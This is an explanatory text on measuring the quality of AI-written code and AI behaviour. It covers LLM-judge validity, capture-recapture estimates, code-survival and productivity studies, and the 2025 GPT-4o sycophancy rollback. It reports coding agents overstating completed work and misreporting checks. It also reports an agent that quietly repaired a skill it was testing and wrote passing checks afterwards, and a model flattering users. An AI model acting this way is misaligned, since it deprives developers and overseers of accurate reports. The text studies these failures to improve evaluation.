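### Criteria that exist only in name

A rubric can include a criterion that doesn't affect the score as intended. Psychologists test for this with a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. The matrix shows the correlations among measurements of at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. Measures of the same quality should agree even when the methods differ (*convergent* evidence), and measures of different qualities shouldn't agree closely just because they share a method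 (*discriminant* evidence).

Suppose an LLM judge rates the function and maintainability of a set of import modules. The company also measures function with hidden files and maintainability by how quickly programmers can add a column. The correlations might be:

| | Judge: function | Judge: maintainability | Hidden files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: maintainability | 0.85 | | |
| Hidden files | 0.60 | 0.55 | |
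| Speed of change | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The judge's ratings of function agree fairly well with the hidden files (0.60). Its ratings of maintainability are almost unrelated to how quickly people can change the code (0.10), but closely follow its ratings of function (0.85). The judge is in effect rating function twice, so its scores leave out maintainability even though the rubric lists it.

Benchmark makers rarely collect this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure similar concepts, which is the first step towards convergent evidence.

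Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, built a partly automatic version of this search for chatbots that give emotional support. They wrote nine dimensions by hand and removed two redundant ones. A language model then proposed new dimensions, and a program kept a change only if it raised the product of four numbers:

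fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

Discrimination is how well the dimensions separate models, reliability is how stable the scores are, transfer is how well they hold up on new topics, and orthogonality is how little the dimensions overlap. The search added four dimensions, for a total of eleven, and then stopped improving.

The study also shows that an overall score can hide a much larger drop in one quality. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points out of ten, while the average of the nine original dimensions fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score for holding back by 3.46 points, so the model could do this when asked.

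But the fitness formula doesn't measure whether a dimension matters to users. It also favours dimensions on which models differ. If every chatbot had the same serious fault, a dimension for that fault wouldn't distinguish them, and the program would be unlikely to add it. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard here. Even if they are, agreement between LLM judges isn't an adequate substitute.

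### Estimating how many problems remain unseen

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The company can do something similar, a method called *capture-recapture*, with two reviewers who independently list the types of problem they find in the same modules:

estimated total = (types the first found × types the second found) / types both found

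Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 types, the second finds 10, and 6 types are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's types, so if the second reviewer also found half of all types, the total is twice 10. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 unseen.

This assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a problem that the first one found than one that the first one missed. In practice, some problems are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 30 types of problem, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious types and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 13 types, and 8.9 of them are found by both, so the formula gives 13 × 13 / 8.9 = 19. Together they have found about 17, so only 2 seem to be missing when the true number is about 13.

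Shared blind spots have the most extreme effect. If neither reviewer can recognise a type of problem, it adds nothing to any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate stays the same however many such types there are.

Karkehabadi and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula, because the practitioners' rubrics give the true total. On two tasks, the single-call rubric covered 82.9% of the practitioners' criteria, the five searches covered 89.5%, and the two together covered 93.4%. The overlap was 82.9 + 89.5 − 93.4 = 79.0%. For every 100 criteria, the formula estimates a total of 82.9 × 89.5 / 79.0 = 93.9, which suggests that only 0.5 were missing from both lists, but 6.6 were. Likely reasons are that both lists came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have missed the same criteria both times, and that some criteria are easier to find than others.

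The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers' lists barely overlap, as may happen when one looks only for security problems and the other only for untidy code. With no overlap, the formula gives no answer. Counting two descriptions of one problem as different types can also reduce the overlap. For reviewers with similar training, or two copies of one model, the result is safer to read as a minimum. The company would learn more by adding a reviewer from a different field, such as a security specialist, and seeing how many new types that person finds.

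## Records of agents at work and what happened later

Ordinary work can reveal problems without anyone having to pick a quality and design a test for it in advance. A security hole that every reviewer missed may come to light once people use a module. If a supplier adds a column to its data and updating the code takes three days, the company learns that something is wrong with the code, even if nobody thought to measure maintainability. The agent's log may also contain evidence of a problem that the agent left out of its report.

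### Reports that developers challenged

Agents misreport everyday work as well as tasks meant to be demanding, like those in OverclaimBench. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found.

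In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined such misreports in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers on public projects agreed to share. They started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept a claim only if the developer had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims.

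They compared each claim with the commands, outputs and files in the log. A later test counted as evidence only if it concerned the same version and conditions as the claim. The logs could not settle 56 of the claims, so the researchers classified the other 339:

| What the report got wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misstated a count, an action or a check's result | 45 | 13.3% |
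| Gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| Credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In 110 of the 235 overstatements, the agent declared work complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised that the code would work under conditions the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof of something further. These categories overlap because some claims had more than one fault. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the developer tried it immediately afterwards.

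In another case, a developer wanted to see every high-severity and critical finding in a search. The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, then told the developer to refresh and search again to see them all. But a default applies only when a request does not specify a limit, and the search page still set a limit of 100 on every request. Anyone who opened the edited file would have seen the new limit, but to find the fault they would have had to follow a request from the search page to the service.

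The agents recognised these errors after a developer pointed them out, but they may not have known about them when they wrote the reports. The sample contains only errors that agents admitted, so it cannot show how often agents fail to recognise an error even after a challenge.

Yang and colleagues also sampled reports from random sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, to estimate how common such claims are. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Tang and colleagues' data included 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, so the 1,221 challenged misreports came from at most 21% of those sessions. Developers therefore probably left many such claims unchallenged, though the search for objections will also have missed some.

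Many of these claims can be checked against the logs. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and its log and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it flagged 59.71% of them. With instructions based on the patterns in the table, it flagged 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms. The annotators had worked with the same patterns, which may have improved the second result.

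Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026. But objections became less frequent overall, so agents may not have misreported their work more often.

### An agent that repaired what it was testing

*AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the chipmaker NVIDIA, where developers write *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent follows to do a particular task. After a developer changed one of these skills, an agent tested it. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired the skill without drawing attention to the fix, ran it again, and gave it a 100% pass on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output.

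This grade was accurate for the repaired skill, but the developers needed to know whether the skill worked as they had written it, because that was the version their users would get. Anand and colleagues point out that any skill the agent can fix will pass such a test. A more capable agent will fix more faults and so hide them from the developers, which could make its grade less informative.

The proposed solution is a separate grading agent that can read the log and the outputs but cannot change anything. The checks must be written before the skill produces any output, and a check that passes only because of a repair counts as a failure. The procedure was tested on a skill whose instructions deliberately used the wrong names for three actions. The old procedure gave the skill a 100% pass, while the new one recorded the initial errors and the repairs, and failed the checks that depended on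 them.

The evidence consists of a few cases and doesn't show how often agents repair what they are testing. Writing the checks first also has the drawback of ruling out criteria that people discover only while grading.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

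OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

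User ratings were a poor safeguard because the update's training had also rewarded the model for a thumbs-up from users. A model trained this way will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The testers had noticed a real problem without identifying it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. One launch that went badly does not show that a company should always act on such unease. To judge how informative a vague warning is, the company would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one carried little information.

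OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a launch if qualitative evidence suggests a problem, even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but only the commitment could help with problems the tests don't measure.

### Agent-written code over the following months

Software projects keep detailed histories, so researchers can look for effects that appear months after a team starts using agents. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it.

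Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose complexity grew by 60% in the adopting projects and by 13% in the others over the same period. The estimated effect of adoption would be:

1.60 / 1.13 − 1 = 0.416, or 41.6%

Those two growth rates are invented, but He and colleagues did estimate a 41.6% effect on complexity. The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without Cursor.

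*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that work more independently and submit whole changes to a project. It separates projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI code editor. The table shows the average effects after adoption.

| Tool adopted | Projects | Matched controls | Lines added per month | Code-analyser warnings | Complexity |
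|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 806 | 1,380 | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Agent as first AI tool | 401 | 606 | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Agent after an AI editor | 117 | 73 | −6.3% | +19.0% | +42.9% |

The first two figures in the last row, for lines added and warnings, are not statistically significant. Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the warnings and complexity remained.

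Much of the increase with Cursor came from having more code. When He and colleagues held the size of the codebase and other trends constant, Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

They also found that more complex projects added less code in the following month. Their equation implies that doubling complexity reduces the lines added by 39%, because 2 to the power −0.718 is 0.61. (The paper gives 64.5%, apparently because of a sign error in the exponent.) For the 41.6% increase in complexity they observed, the reduction is about 22%, which is too small to cancel the initial gain. Another likely reason the gain faded is that developers lost interest in Cursor. In months when developers were still editing its settings, they continued to add more code than expected.

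The groups may also not have been comparable. Two months before adopting the agent, the projects that already used an AI editor had significantly higher complexity than expected. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a concern, though they found no sustained difference in earlier trends.

The results also varied widely between projects. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without shared instructions or settings for AI tools, and by 27% in projects with them. Written instructions may have limited the increase, but teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways.

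Complexity and warnings are also metrics that someone chose in advance, and they too leave out aspects of quality. He et al. note that complexity measures were designed for human-written code and may not suit code written by agents. Tracking whether people later change the code seems to avoid the omissions that come from choosing metrics in advance, since people might change it for any reason.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects to see how soon anyone modified them. With every merged contribution weighted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed at any given time than a human's line in the same project. This is evidence against the worry that agents write disposable code.

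The same team, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), then ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to test how far the answer depended on the method. Code from agents that work under close supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, changed sooner than human code. But a single edit can replace thousands of lines, and after the team allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

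Even a reliable measure of how long code survives would be hard to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people and agents changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones. The agent-written files may have been stable, or few people may have used them. People may also have avoided changing them because they were hard to understand, as could happen with the 900-line import module.

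### Developers who thought they were faster

The time a developer spends on a task can also reflect qualities that the metrics leave out, because the task takes longer when an agent's code is confusing, subtly wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the project. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this time in the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial later supplied tasks for METR's review of test-passing patches.

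Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined the tasks before the draw, so splitting work into smaller pieces or producing more lines of code could not by itself make AI look helpful.

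The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

The researchers calculated the slowdown from the developers' own time records. The developers therefore had much of the relevant information, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. People can misjudge how well an AI tool is working even when they have just spent hours using it.

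Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the result, such as the size of the projects and the developers' inexperience with the tools. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The measured time ended when the developers had finished the work and any changes that reviewers asked for, so it did not include later maintenance.

A follow-up by METR (2026) involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

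METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have affected who took part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

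The follow-up also shows a limit of using time as the outcome. Some participants reported that their code quality, or how much they documented and tested, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If AI saves an hour but the developer writes no documentation, the hour saved overstates the gain.

### Following the import modules

The company could record how long every later change to an import module takes. How soon these records become informative depends on how often changes occur. If a typical supplier adds a column every eight months, the company may wait most of a year to learn about one module, but with thirty modules it will see about four such changes a month. OpenAI found its problem within days because people were talking to the model all the time.

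A change may be slow because the code is bad, the programmer is new, or the supplier's request is unclear. To separate these causes, the company could keep a tidy and a messy version of some modules and randomly assign each programmer to one version. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of change. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, agents maintained the code. When the starting code came from an agent, their success rate fell by an average of 4.05 percentage points on bug fixes and 8.21 points on tasks that reorganised existing code, so a company that tested only bug fixes would have seen a smaller problem.

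If the messy versions take longer, the company still has to find out why. Programmers could note what held them up as they work, such as having to change a column name in eleven places. The company could then add that problem to its rubric and check for it before the next module goes into service.

Waiting for complaints would take less work, but it would distort the record. Suppose 20 of 200 modules drop rows and another 20 write bank details to an unprotected log. The finance team notices missing rows from 15 modules, but nobody has a reason to open the logs. The list of incidents then has 15 entries about missing rows and none about security. If the company instead had a security specialist review 50 modules chosen at random, about five of them would expose bank details.

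Recording the time of every change would not reveal this fault either, because writing bank details to a log does not slow anyone down and may not harm the company until the wrong person reads them.
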